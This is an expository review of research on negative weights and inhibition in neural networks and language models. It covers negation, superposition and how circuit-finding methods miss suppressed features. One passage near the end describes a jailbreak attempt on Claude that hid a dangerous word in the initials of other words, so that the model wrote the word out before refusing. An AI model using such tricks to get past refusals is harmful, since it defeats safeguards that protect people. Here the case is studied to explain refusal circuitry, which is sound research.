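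A group of attention heads in the middle and later layers caused errors on negated prompts by promoting words associated with the negated one, such as "bird" after "fly". Zhou and colleagues switched off the attention layers from a chosen layer onwards by letting the last word of the prompt attend only to itself and the first token. With the best starting layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral.

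They then followed the negation through the network:

1. Early attention layers carry "not" to the position of the negated word. By the fourth layer, a simple linear classifier can detect it there almost perfectly.
2. Attention layers around layer 14 carry information about the whole phrase to the end of the prompt. Switching them off makes the model much worse at negation.
3. Later MLPs promote suitable answers.

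Zhou and colleagues converted the output of each attention layer directly into logits to see what the middle layers contribute. These outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". A second language model checked the ten most promoted words. In over 80% of the examples, at least one layer promoted a word related to the negated phrase. In over 30%, a layer also suppressed words related to the concept itself, such as "Europeans" for "not Europe".

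These percentages measure how often recognisable words appear, not how much each mechanism contributes to the answer. The tests in which Zhou and colleagues switched off or replaced attention layers can't separate the mechanisms either, because they measure the difference between two logits, which grows by the same amount whether "solid" rises or "gas" falls.

The MLPs provide further evidence for construction. Zhou and colleagues examined about 20 prompts in Llama with a sparse autoencoder and found features that promote suitable answers for eight of them. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one such feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The words these features suppressed mostly made no sense. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

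Construction does not require inhibition. Let n be 1 if the prompt contains "not" and g be 1 if it contains "gas", and suppose the logits are

gas: g

solid: 2·ReLU(n + g − 1).

| n | g | logit of "gas" | logit of "solid" | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | gas |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | solid |

All the weights are positive, and neither logit ever falls when an input rises. The answer still changes from "gas" to "solid" because the model outputs the word with the higher logit, which has the same effect as subtracting one logit from the other. A network with several competing outputs can therefore process "not" without a negative weight, but if its only output were a score for "gas", adding "not" could not lower that score.

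Real models may still use negative weights to build the negated phrase. Zhou and colleagues examined which words each component promotes or suppresses, but a component that promotes "solid" may depend on inhibition from earlier components.

In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues studied a wider range of negations in Google's Gemma-2-27B. They used invented words so that the model could not rely on world knowledge. A small set of features in layer 10 became active for "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-", and changing these features reversed the model's logical conclusion. The model thus represented negation as an active feature, which later layers can detect with a positive weight. Although GPT-2 small has heads that suppress names, it did barely better than chance on the same logical tasks.

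### Removing negative weights after training

Differential Backpack models weight word senses by subtracting one softmax from another. They allow a direct comparison between deleting inhibition and training without it. Skianis, Nikolentzos and colleagues trained versions with and without this subtraction, each with about 70 million parameters, and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 24 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely ones.

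| model | perplexity |
|---|---|
| trained with negative sense weights | 23.5 |
| same model, negative sense weights removed afterwards | 350 |
| trained without negative sense weights | 24.6 |

In the first model, negative weights make up 45% of the total absolute weight. Skianis and colleagues set them to 0 and rescaled the other weights to keep the overall sum the same. This made the model almost useless, but a model that never had negative weights is only about one point worse than the original.

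Deleting negative weights from a trained network shows what that network relies on. To find out whether another network could do the same job without them, we can train one that way. A unit might compute x as (x + y) − y. If we delete the negative weight, the unit wrongly responds to y alone, but if we train it without negative weights, it can read x directly. The lower bounds for monotone circuits apply to every possible circuit without negation, so they concern what other networks could do. A rise in perplexity after deletion is therefore not evidence for or against such a bound.

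A model trained without negative sense weights can still subtract in other ways. Its sense vectors can contain negative numbers, and so can the weights of the transformer that computes how to combine them. For example, suppose each word has a vector u, and after the words a and b the model should output 1.5u_a − 0.5u_b. If every word has two sense vectors, 1.5u and −0.5u, the model can take the first from a and the second from b, each with a weight of +1.

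Skianis and colleagues tested small models on this task. With one sense per word, the differential model had no error, while the model without negative weights had a squared error of 0.275. With two senses, training failed to find the solution above and the error stayed at 0.275. It fell to 0.092 with four senses and to 0.002 with sixteen. The language models in the table have sixteen senses per word, which may partly explain why the restriction reduces their performance so little.

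Training results also depend on how easily a model learns. When Skianis and colleagues allowed the sense weights to take any value, perplexity rose to 26.7, although this model can represent everything the others can. Another rule for negative weights, Cog Attention, made 39% of the weight negative but gave a perplexity of 24.7, no better than a model without negative weights. Adding the two softmax outputs instead of subtracting one from the other achieved only 28% of the improvement, so most of the improvement comes from subtraction.

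The negative weights cancel the wrong meaning of the ambiguous word "bank", but they also do other things. In a financial context, the weight of the word's river sense drops from −0.10 to −0.50, whereas the model without negative weights can only leave that weight close to zero. Deleting the negative weights did slightly less damage after words with eight or more meanings than after words with only one, and it did the most damage after punctuation and fragments of words.

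The pattern persists in larger models. Removing the negative weights from a model with 350 million parameters raises its perplexity from 20.0 to 376. But the advantage of training with negative weights shrinks from 1.08 points at 70 million parameters to 0.52 at 350 million, while their share of the total weight hardly changes. The amount of inhibition in a model therefore poorly predicts how much the model benefits from it.

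A further experiment shows the difference between inhibiting a signal and leaving it out. For 20 profession words, Skianis and colleagues found the sense that most strongly favoured "he" or "she" and changed its weight by hand. In the differential model with 170 million parameters, setting the weight to 0 reduced gender bias by 27.9%, and making it negative reduced the bias by 39.7%. In the model trained without negative weights, the reductions were 30.8% and 31.4%, so making the weight negative added almost nothing.

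### Transformers with some non-negative weights

Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, restricted a different part of the transformer. They took T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, and replaced each of its MLP blocks with

h + A†g(Ah).

Here h is the layer's state, and the fixed matrix A turns it into scores for chosen properties. The small network g has only non-negative weights, and A† converts its output back into a change in the state. Raising one score therefore cannot lower another within the block.

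The guarantee does not extend to individual coordinates of h. A and A† may contain negative numbers, so raising one coordinate can still lower another. Cooper and colleagues also left attention unrestricted so that negation and contrast could enter through it. They compare this to a monotone circuit with negated inputs, but attention layers come between the restricted blocks, so the model can introduce new negations at every layer. The lower bounds for monotone networks therefore do not apply to it.

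| model | weights kept non-negative | where subtraction remains possible | cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack without negative sense weights | weights that combine word senses | sense vectors, underlying transformer | perplexity 24.6 instead of 23.5 |
| partly monotone T5-small | weights inside g | attention, A and A† | validation loss 2.54 instead of 2.21 |

If the loss is the usual average per token, the second cost is larger than it looks, with a perplexity of about 12.7 instead of 9.1. The model's summaries were less affected. On 200 news articles, their overlap with reference summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, fell from 25.0 to 24.2, which is within the margin of error. ROUGE-L is a coarse measure, though, since the original T5-small scored 26.6 without the extra training that both models received.

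However, the restricted model was harder to attack. HotFlip, an attack that replaces up to five tokens to worsen the model's predictions, raised the loss by more than 10% on 63% of the articles for the ordinary model and 19% for the restricted one. HotFlip chooses replacements using the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the loss. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the non-negative weights help push neurons into ranges where their output barely changes, which weakens these gradients. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from HotFlip failing to find harmful replacements that still exist.

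## Negative weights in networks that compute many ANDs at once, 2024 to 2026

A ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two inputs with positive weights, so a network with one neuron per AND needs no negative weights. But language models seem to have far more features than neurons, so each neuron has to help compute many ANDs. Researchers call this computation in superposition and study it with a simple task. A layer receives m inputs, only a few of which are 1 at a time, and has to compute many pairwise ANDs with far fewer neurons than ANDs. Theorists have built networks for this task that need hardly any negative weights, but networks trained on similar tasks use them heavily.

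### Networks built by hand

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Kaarel Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. To read off x AND y, they average the outputs of all neurons that receive both x and y.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron receives any given input with probability 1/10. About 100 neurons then receive both x and y. If only x and y are 1, each of these neurons outputs 1, so their average output is 1. If only x and a third input z are 1, about ten of these neurons also receive z and output 1, so the average is about 0.1. The layer thus provides all 499,500 pairwise ANDs with small errors. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, where m is the number of inputs.

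Apart from the biases, nothing in this network is negative. It is therefore monotone, and interference can only make its answers too high.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random weights of both signs can compute many ANDs at once without training. To read off x AND y, they add the outputs of the neurons whose weights for x and y have the same sign and subtract the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. For weights drawn from a standard normal distribution and no other active inputs, the average outputs are as follows.

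| active inputs | neurons with same signs | neurons with opposite signs | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x or y alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. Since a random layer has learned nothing, being able to read a property off a layer is weak evidence that the network uses it.

In both networks each input has its own coordinate, and so does each output. Adler and Shavit study the harder case in which inputs and outputs are in superposition too. They compute m′ ANDs with O(√m′ · log m′) neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. When each input belongs to only one AND, the method is simple:

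1. Recover each input approximately, by averaging the neurons that represent it.
2. Give each AND a random set of neurons, its code, and send both of its inputs to all the neurons in that code with weight 1. With a bias of −1, these neurons become active only if both inputs are 1, apart from interference.
3. Average over each code to get the results, and store them in superposition for the next layer.
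4. Clean up, by setting values near 0 to 0 and values near 1 to 1.

The first three steps need only non-negative weights. In the clean-up, a negative bias is enough to remove small values, but setting both 0.9 and 1.1 to 1 requires an output that levels off. As shown earlier, ReLU neurons can level off only by subtraction. For example, 2·ReLU(z − 1/4) − 2·ReLU(z − 3/4) is 0 for z up to 1/4 and 1 from 3/4 onwards.

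Adler and Shavit also prove that about √(m′ log m′) neurons are necessary. The weights must specify which pairs of inputs the network combines, which takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight holds a constant number of bits, n² must be at least proportional to m′ log m′. Ignoring constants, a million ANDs need at least 4,500 neurons, and the construction uses 20,000. The argument depends only on the number of bits, so it holds for weights of either sign. A version of it also covers networks that are wrong on some inputs. The lower bound also implies that n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) features, although they can store exponentially many.

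| network | in superposition | neurons | negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, random subsets | neurons | power of log m | none |
| Hänni and colleagues, random weights | neurons | power of log m | about half of all weights |
| Adler and Shavit, each input in one AND | inputs, neurons, outputs | √m′ · log m′ | clean-up only |

### Sixteen inputs and eight ANDs

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained small networks on logical formulas to see whether training would find such codes. They read the results directly from the signs of the weights and biases, a method they call combinatorial interpretability. A version listed for the 2026 ICLR conference is titled *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*.

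Adler, Alistarh and Shavit's first example has 16 inputs, paired into eight ANDs, and the output should be 1 if at least one AND is true. The trained network has a code for each AND, which is a set of hidden neurons to which both inputs have positive weights, and these codes overlap. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, form an AND and both have positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and neuron 4 also belongs to the codes of three other ANDs. The network could have used a separate neuron for each AND, because the function is monotone and there are 16 hidden neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit suspect that training finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber solutions with separate neurons.

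The neurons in these codes have positive output weights and negative biases, as in the hand-built construction. But overlapping codes cause false signals. For example, inputs 3 and 4 do not form an AND, yet both excite neurons 0 and 4. Neuron 3 corrects this by lowering the output when both inputs are on, since it has positive weights from inputs 3 and 4 and a negative output weight. Its weight from input 11 is negative, so it barely activates when inputs 3 and 11 are on.

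The arithmetic is easiest to follow if every weight is 1 or −1, each code neuron has a bias of −1, and neuron 3 has no bias.

| inputs that are on | code neurons excited by both | their contribution | contribution of neuron 3 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 0, 4 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 alone | none | 0 | −1 | −1 |

When two inputs are active, a threshold between 2 and 6 would work without neuron 3. But the training examples had up to six active inputs, and false signals add up. If inputs 0, 1, 3 and 7 are on, no AND is true, yet neuron 4 alone contributes 3.

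The network computes a monotone function, but the sum it uses isn't monotone. In the last row of the table, switching on input 3 lowers the sum from 0 to −1. The output is still correct because the answer is "no" either way.

Neurons such as neuron 3 are the negative witnesses mentioned earlier. Most of them have weights of opposite signs for the two inputs of an AND, so they respond when one input is on without its partner, while code neurons have weights of the same sign for both. In both kinds of neuron the two weights are similar in size, which makes it possible to recover the formula. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit ignored the signs and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar in size. This almost always identified all the pairs if the network had been trained on enough examples to learn the formula well.

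### ANDs of four inputs

The next networks had 32 inputs and learned to detect whether at least one of several four-input ANDs was true. In the "no" examples, some AND had three of its four inputs on, so the networks had to distinguish ANDs with all four inputs on from those with only three.

One common type of negative witness has weights of about −1, −1, −1 and +2 for the inputs a, b, c and d, and a bias of +1. It computes

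ReLU(2d − a − b − c + 1),

and its output weight is negative.

| inputs that are on | output of the neuron | effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| d | 3 | lowers it |
| a, d | 2 | lowers it |
| a, b, d | 1 | lowers it |
| a, b, c, d | 0 | none |
| a, b, c | 0 | none |

If d is on, the neuron signals "no" unless the other three inputs are also on. It does not signal "no" when only d is off, so another neuron has to detect that case, for example one with its +2 weight on a different input.

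The timing during training suggests that these neurons matter. In networks with 32 hidden neurons and four ANDs, the codes with four positive weights formed within the first two passes through the data and then hardly changed. The error was still about 55%, no better than guessing, since half of the examples were positive. The error disappeared only later, as negative witnesses with two positive and two negative weights gave way to the type above. This evidence is correlational, since nobody tested the effect of deleting the negative witnesses.

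The importance of negative weights also depends on the task. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained another network to detect four 1s in a row among 128 inputs. The network was correct more than 92% of the time when it used only the neurons with positive output weights, compared with almost 99% when it used all its neurons.

Even the share of hidden neurons with negative output weights depends on the training data. For the same function, the share was about half with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and very small with 90% positive examples.

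Only a limited number of codes fit into a network. In these networks, about half of the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of the weights into those neurons are positive. The negative weights are needed too, because a neuron with only positive weights couldn't distinguish four inputs of one AND from four inputs of different ANDs. This means about 256 of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights into 32 neurons are available for codes. Each AND uses four of them per neuron, so there is room for 64 all-positive patterns, or two per AND if there are 32 ANDs. The trained networks reached almost exactly this number.

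Errors started to rise once the average fell below about 1.5 to 2 patterns per AND, which happened when there were roughly as many ANDs as hidden neurons. The networks learned no other method for larger numbers of ANDs. So although the codes overlapped, these networks did not compute more features than they had neurons, as Adler, Alistarh and Shavit acknowledge.

### Negated inputs and De Morgan's law

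Some formulas can't do without negation. One network learned

(x₈ AND x₁₇ AND x₂₀ AND NOT x₂₈) OR (x₁₉ AND x₂₂ AND x₂₃ AND NOT x₁₀).

The code for the first clause has positive weights for x₈, x₁₇ and x₂₀ and a negative weight for x₂₈. The network's output was 0.9999 when the first three inputs were on, and fell to 0.0015 when x₂₈ was also on. x₂₈ lowers the output by inhibiting the neurons in the code and by exciting negative witnesses.

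Another network had to compute an AND of eight ORs, such as (x₃ OR x₁₁) and (x₉ OR x₁₂). Its hidden neurons detected when both inputs of an OR were off, and any one of them could switch the output off, which by De Morgan's law gives the same function. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit had expected the network to compute the ORs in the hidden layer and combine them at the output.

The ReLU is a likely explanation. As shown earlier, an OR computed by adding x and y can reach 2 and make up for another OR that is 0. ReLU(1 − x − y), which detects that both are off, never exceeds 1, so it avoids this problem. The function is monotone, but the network computes it with negative weights in both layers. Switching on x turns off a neuron that would have lowered the output.

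### A network in which every neuron helps with every AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the original task of computing all pairwise ANDs. It had 100 inputs, usually with three active at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons for 4,950 ANDs. The network connected every neuron to every input, whereas the sparse design of Hänni and colleagues leaves most neurons unconnected to a given input. Each neuron used only two different weights, typically about +0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

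For any two inputs x and y, there are four kinds of neurons, depending on the signs of the two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, they respond as follows.

| active inputs | A: both positive | B: only x positive | C: only y positive | D: both negative | 4(A + D − B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| x alone | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
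| y alone | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training thus arrived at the same read-out as for random weights, adding the neurons with equal signs and subtracting those with opposite signs.

Negative weights also reduce the average interference from other active inputs. A third active input raises the sum by 0.1 in three quarters of the neurons and lowers it by 0.25 in the rest, so its average effect is close to zero. The read-out can then average out the remaining noise over hundreds of neurons. According to Newgas's approximate analysis, this design is more accurate than the sparse one when few inputs are active. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also favours spreading a computation over many neurons. The network still learned this solution when it had enough neurons for one per AND. With ten or more active inputs, however, it began to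 learn cruder approximations such as 0.4(x + y).

### Two jobs of a negative weight

Negative weights have two uses in these networks. The first is to compute non-monotone functions. When x₂₈ has to switch an output off, neurons with only positive weights cannot replace the inhibition, however many there are, unless the network also receives NOT x₂₈ as an input.

The second use of negative weights is to cancel interference while the network computes a monotone function, as in neuron 3 of the 16-input network. Positive weights would be enough there if each AND had its own neuron, so the inhibition results from the way the ANDs share neurons.

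The two jobs can be hard to tell apart, because the same hidden neurons can serve both. In Newgas's network, the combination 4(A + D − B − C) gives x AND y, and a different combination of the same four kinds of neurons,

(20/3)(B + C) − (40/3)D,

gives x XOR y. The weights into the hidden layer are identical in both cases. A method that filters out interference weights would therefore have to know what later layers compute from these neurons.

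How much a network saves by cancelling unwanted contributions depends on the function. For ANDs that don't share inputs, Adler and Shavit's network subtracts only in the clean-up. The same counting argument applies to these ANDs, so no other network of this kind, whatever the signs of its weights, can reduce the number of neurons by more than a factor of about √(log m′), ignoring constants. For matching, cancellation saves exponentially many gates.

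### Negative weights from dropout

Training can also introduce noise that makes negative weights useful. Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen inputs and hidden neurons at each step, often half of them, and scales up the others to compensate. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2017) studies dropout on what may be the simplest monotone data set. It has only two examples: the output should be 0 when all K inputs are 0, and 1 when they are all 1.

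Without dropout, a network can fit this by averaging the inputs with positive weights. With dropout, the number of inputs that remain on varies from step to step, and so does their average. A better network outputs the same value whenever at least one input is left. For three inputs it can use the neurons

x₁, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

If any input is on, exactly one neuron in the group is active, the one for the first active input, so the neurons sum to 1 for 001, 011 and 111. Many copies of this group even out the effect of switching off hidden neurons.

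ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't level off like this, because they are supermodular. Helmbold and Long prove that for more than 18 inputs and enough hidden neurons, every network that minimises the expected error under dropout has at least one negative weight. For 20 inputs, the expected squared error is at least 1/720 with non-negative weights, but can come arbitrarily close to 1/2,000,000 if negative weights are allowed. For two inputs, it is at least 1/8 with non-negative weights and about 1/10 with negative weights allowed.

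The theorem describes the best possible networks, which training may not reach. But it shows that negative weights in a trained network need not reflect anything in the data. Here they only make the output less sensitive to noise from the training method.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

The trained networks above don't show whether training produces computation in superposition in the full sense. The networks for ANDs of four inputs failed once there were more ANDs than neurons, and Newgas gave each input and output its own coordinate.

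Another candidate, from Dan Braun and colleagues in 2025, was a network with 50 hidden neurons that appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. It had lower error than a network that computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a connection that bypassed the hidden layer and, as a side effect, added a small mixture of the other inputs to each output. The hidden neurons therefore had to learn ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixture, and they lowered the error mainly by fitting M. Without M, the network did no better than one that ignores half of the inputs. A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point.

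Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then got the intended behaviour by removing the bypass and training the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more. Suppose a network can either compute one output perfectly and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so training on the square favours ignoring one output. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.82, so training on the fourth power favours computing both roughly.

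The new network computed all 100 ReLUs about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was about 1/28 that of a network that ignores half of the inputs. Each input had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity caused by one input to the neurons of another input's code, the network's strongest output was always the one for the second input.

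The weights were about +0.34 within a code and −0.02 outside it, so a single positive input activates only the neurons in its own code and slightly inhibits the rest. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, which limits interference between overlapping codes. The target is monotone, meaning that no output should fall when an input rises, so the negative weights serve only to limit interference and not to compute negation.

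A network rebuilt from only the list of codes and three numbers, two for the input weights and one for the scale of the output weights, had only 13% more loss than the original. This is good evidence that a trained layer can compute more functions than it has neurons. However, the result depends on the loss function. With squared error, the same network still ignored half of its inputs.

### Signs of error correction in language models

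In deep networks, small errors from interference can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert error-correcting layers between the layers that compute ANDs. A network with these layers needs roughly m^(2/3) neurons per layer to imitate a deep circuit with m gates per layer, as long as few gates are active at once. If language models compute in superposition, they should also suppress interference while preserving real features.

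Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed a model's state in an early layer and measured how much the state near the last layer changed. Small changes had almost no effect, but above a certain size the effect rose abruptly. They asked whether a mixture of two features has to be larger than a pure feature to have an effect.

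They estimated feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". If a and b are the amounts of two features in a change, each divided by the amount that has an effect on its own, the boundary follows the curve

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the model responds only to the overall size of the change, so mixtures are as effective as pure features. If p is greater than 2, mixtures have to be larger than pure features to have the same effect.

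| directions in Gemma-2-9B | average p |
|---|---|
| from pairs of prompts | 2.42 |
| from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 |
| from a search for directions with large effects | 2.21 |
| random | 2.03 |
| differences between random prompts | 2.05 |
| principal components | 2.03 |

The result for pairs of prompts also held in the other five models. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, p fell to 2.

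The effect is small. At the median p of 2.3 for directions from pairs of prompts, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure feature. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, or 12% to 15% larger, and it fell when the directions were slightly off. The real features of language models are unknown, so the directions tested in them may also be slightly off, and the true p may be higher. But the effect could also arise because the models are robust to small changes for reasons unrelated to superposition, or because they push unusual states back towards familiar ones. In preliminary searches, some directions with a high p did not behave like features.

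Even if language models correct errors, this test can't show whether they use inhibition to do so. It measures whether a model ignores small signals, and a model can do that with just a negative bias.

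## How circuit-finding methods handle inhibition, 2020 to 2026

Most methods for finding circuits in trained networks record negative connections between active units, but they have more trouble with units that inhibition has switched off. The features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders are never negative, and on any one input almost all of them are 0. A feature's value alone does not show whether it is 0 because nothing excites it or because inhibition cancels strong excitation.

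### Where signs survive

| method | negative effects between active units | units that inhibition has switched off |
|---|---|---|
| reading weights | visible | their weights are visible, but not when they matter |
| activation patching | visible if the measure of the output has a sign | visible if the replacement turns them on |
| sparse feature circuits | visible | visible if the contrasting prompt turns them on |
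| attribution graphs of transcoder features | visible | missing unless someone adds them |
| attribution graphs of neurons | visible, unless a cutoff removes negative outputs | usually missing |
| weight-sparse transformers | visible as single weights | their weights are visible, and few enough to check |

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with 0 or with its activity on another prompt, then measures how the output changes. If the measure is the difference between two logits, its sign shows whether the component helped or hurt the answer. But the automated method ACDC measures how far the whole output distribution moves, which is never negative, so it keeps an important inhibitory component in the circuit without showing that it inhibits. The result also depends on the replacement value, because setting a feature to 0 has no effect if it is already 0, while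 giving it its value from another prompt can turn it on.

In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, which apply the same idea to the features of sparse autoencoders. They estimate each feature's effect by multiplying the change in its activity between two prompts by the output's sensitivity to that feature. A feature that is active on only one of the prompts can therefore receive a score.

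Attribution graphs have signed edges, but the procedure that prunes them ignores the signs. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node, scale them to add up to 1, and rank nodes by the total strength of their paths to the output. If a node receives +5 from one feature and −4.9 from another, the two features get shares of 0.51 and 0.49, although the node's total input is only 0.1. Strong inhibition therefore survives pruning. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative edges to 0 first, which would remove the inhibition.

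Ameisen and colleagues also checked this influence score on 20 prompts by deleting each feature and measuring how much later features changed. The correlation between the score and the measured change was 0.72. Both quantities were unsigned, so the result supports the predicted sizes of the effects but not their directions. Ameisen and colleagues checked the directions separately in case studies.

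The same kind of graph can use neurons in place of transcoder features. Neurons in many recent models can have negative outputs, so a neuron that is not positively active may still send a signal. When Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons, they set every neuron output below a threshold to 0, which discarded those negative signals.

### The "can't answer" circuit

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, and it produced "Pickleball". This was a guess, because the model has no information about anyone of that name. When they asked it the same question in a chat, it produced an apology saying that it could not find a record of him.

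The attribution graph for the model's apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. This group received excitation from features that are active in almost any chat with a user, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names excited the group further. Other features pushed the model to name a sport, but they were too weak to determine the output.

For Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated features for known people and known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features, so these were inactive or less active than before.

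A simplified version shows why this inhibition is easy to miss. Let d be 1 in every chat, let k be 1 if the model knows the person and 0 otherwise, and let the "can't answer" feature be c = ReLU(d − k).

| person | d | k | c | edge from d to c | edge from k to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | none, because k is inactive |
| Jordan | 1 | 1 | 0 | none, because c is not in the graph | none, because c is not in the graph |

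The negative edge appears in neither graph because its source is inactive on the Batkin prompt and its target, c, is inactive on the Jordan prompt. If the inhibition were weaker, c would stay active on the Jordan prompt and the edge would appear in that graph. Complete inhibition is therefore harder to see in these graphs than partial inhibition.

The researchers knew from the Batkin prompt which features to look for, so they could find the connection by tracing the inputs to those features on the Jordan prompt.

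Interventions supported the explanation. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit probably explains only part of the behaviour.

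The circuit may also explain some false answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. A full explanation of the false answer must include why the "can't answer" features were not active enough to prevent it.

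Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes "that only active features are involved", which can fail when inhibition has switched a feature off. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they suspect it matters, but a transcoder may have tens of millions of them on any prompt. Having to suspect a particular feature also removes the main attraction of these graphs, which is that they require no hypothesis in advance.

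Their main remedy is to compare pairs of prompts, such as the Batkin and Jordan prompts, and examine every feature that is active on at least one of them. This reduces the search to features that the second prompt turns on. It works only if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt, which requires already having some idea of what the model is doing.

However, a feature can be inactive without being suppressed. In one attempt to get around Claude's safety training, a prompt hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words. The model wrote the word out and did not immediately refuse to continue, and the graph did not show why the refusal features had stayed inactive. They seem to have lacked excitation because the model had not yet combined the word with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated a feature for that combination, the model could refuse at once.

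### Filtering weights by co-occurrence

Inhibition should be easier to find in the weights themselves, because they are the same on every prompt. For any two transcoder features in different layers, one can calculate a virtual weight, which measures how strongly the earlier feature's output directly feeds the later feature. But interference gives almost every pair a nonzero virtual weight, including pairs that never affect each other on real text.

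Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together. If a is the activity of the source and b that of the target, the adjusted weight is

V × (average of a·b) / (average of b).

Suppose other features always contribute a total of 2 to the target, and the source is active at strength 1 on half of all inputs.

| virtual weight | target when source is on | target when source is off | adjusted weight |
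|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3 | 2 | +0.60 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | −0.33 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.30 |
| −3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The weight of −3 has the largest effect in the table because it switches the target feature off completely. The two features are therefore never active together, so the co-occurrence adjustment gives this weight the same value as a weight with no effect. Ameisen and colleagues warn that filtering by co-occurrence will miss inhibitory weights for this reason.

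In data from about 150 million tokens, large negative weights were less common among pairs of features that were ever active together than among all pairs. This is consistent with some of these weights preventing the target feature from becoming active, but others may be pure interference. Separating the two requires knowing whether the target would have been active without the source, which co-occurrence does not measure.

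Ameisen and colleagues used a filter that avoids this difficulty in their study of addition. They kept every feature that was active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. Two features can both pass this filter without ever being active on the same problem, so the data still include weights by which one feature consistently switches off another. The filter works only for a narrow task whose inputs researchers can list.

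### Removing features one at a time

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest deleting active features and looking for inactive ones that then turn on. This could reveal suppressed features without a second prompt, but it would miss some of them if several features inhibit the same target.

Let c = ReLU(1 − k₁ − k₂), where k₁ stands for a known person and k₂ for a known answer. If both are 1, deleting either one leaves c at 0, so single deletions miss the inhibition. Deleting both raises c to 1. Testing all pairs of active features would therefore find the inhibition, but the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features. If three features inhibited c in this way, finding the inhibition would require testing triples.

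The same difficulty arises with excitation when either of two components can produce an answer on its own. Deleting one changes little, so researchers who delete them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a circuit's connections into three kinds of gate. If a component B receives signals from A₁ and A₂, B can be an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate. In an ADDER gate, each signal contributes separately.

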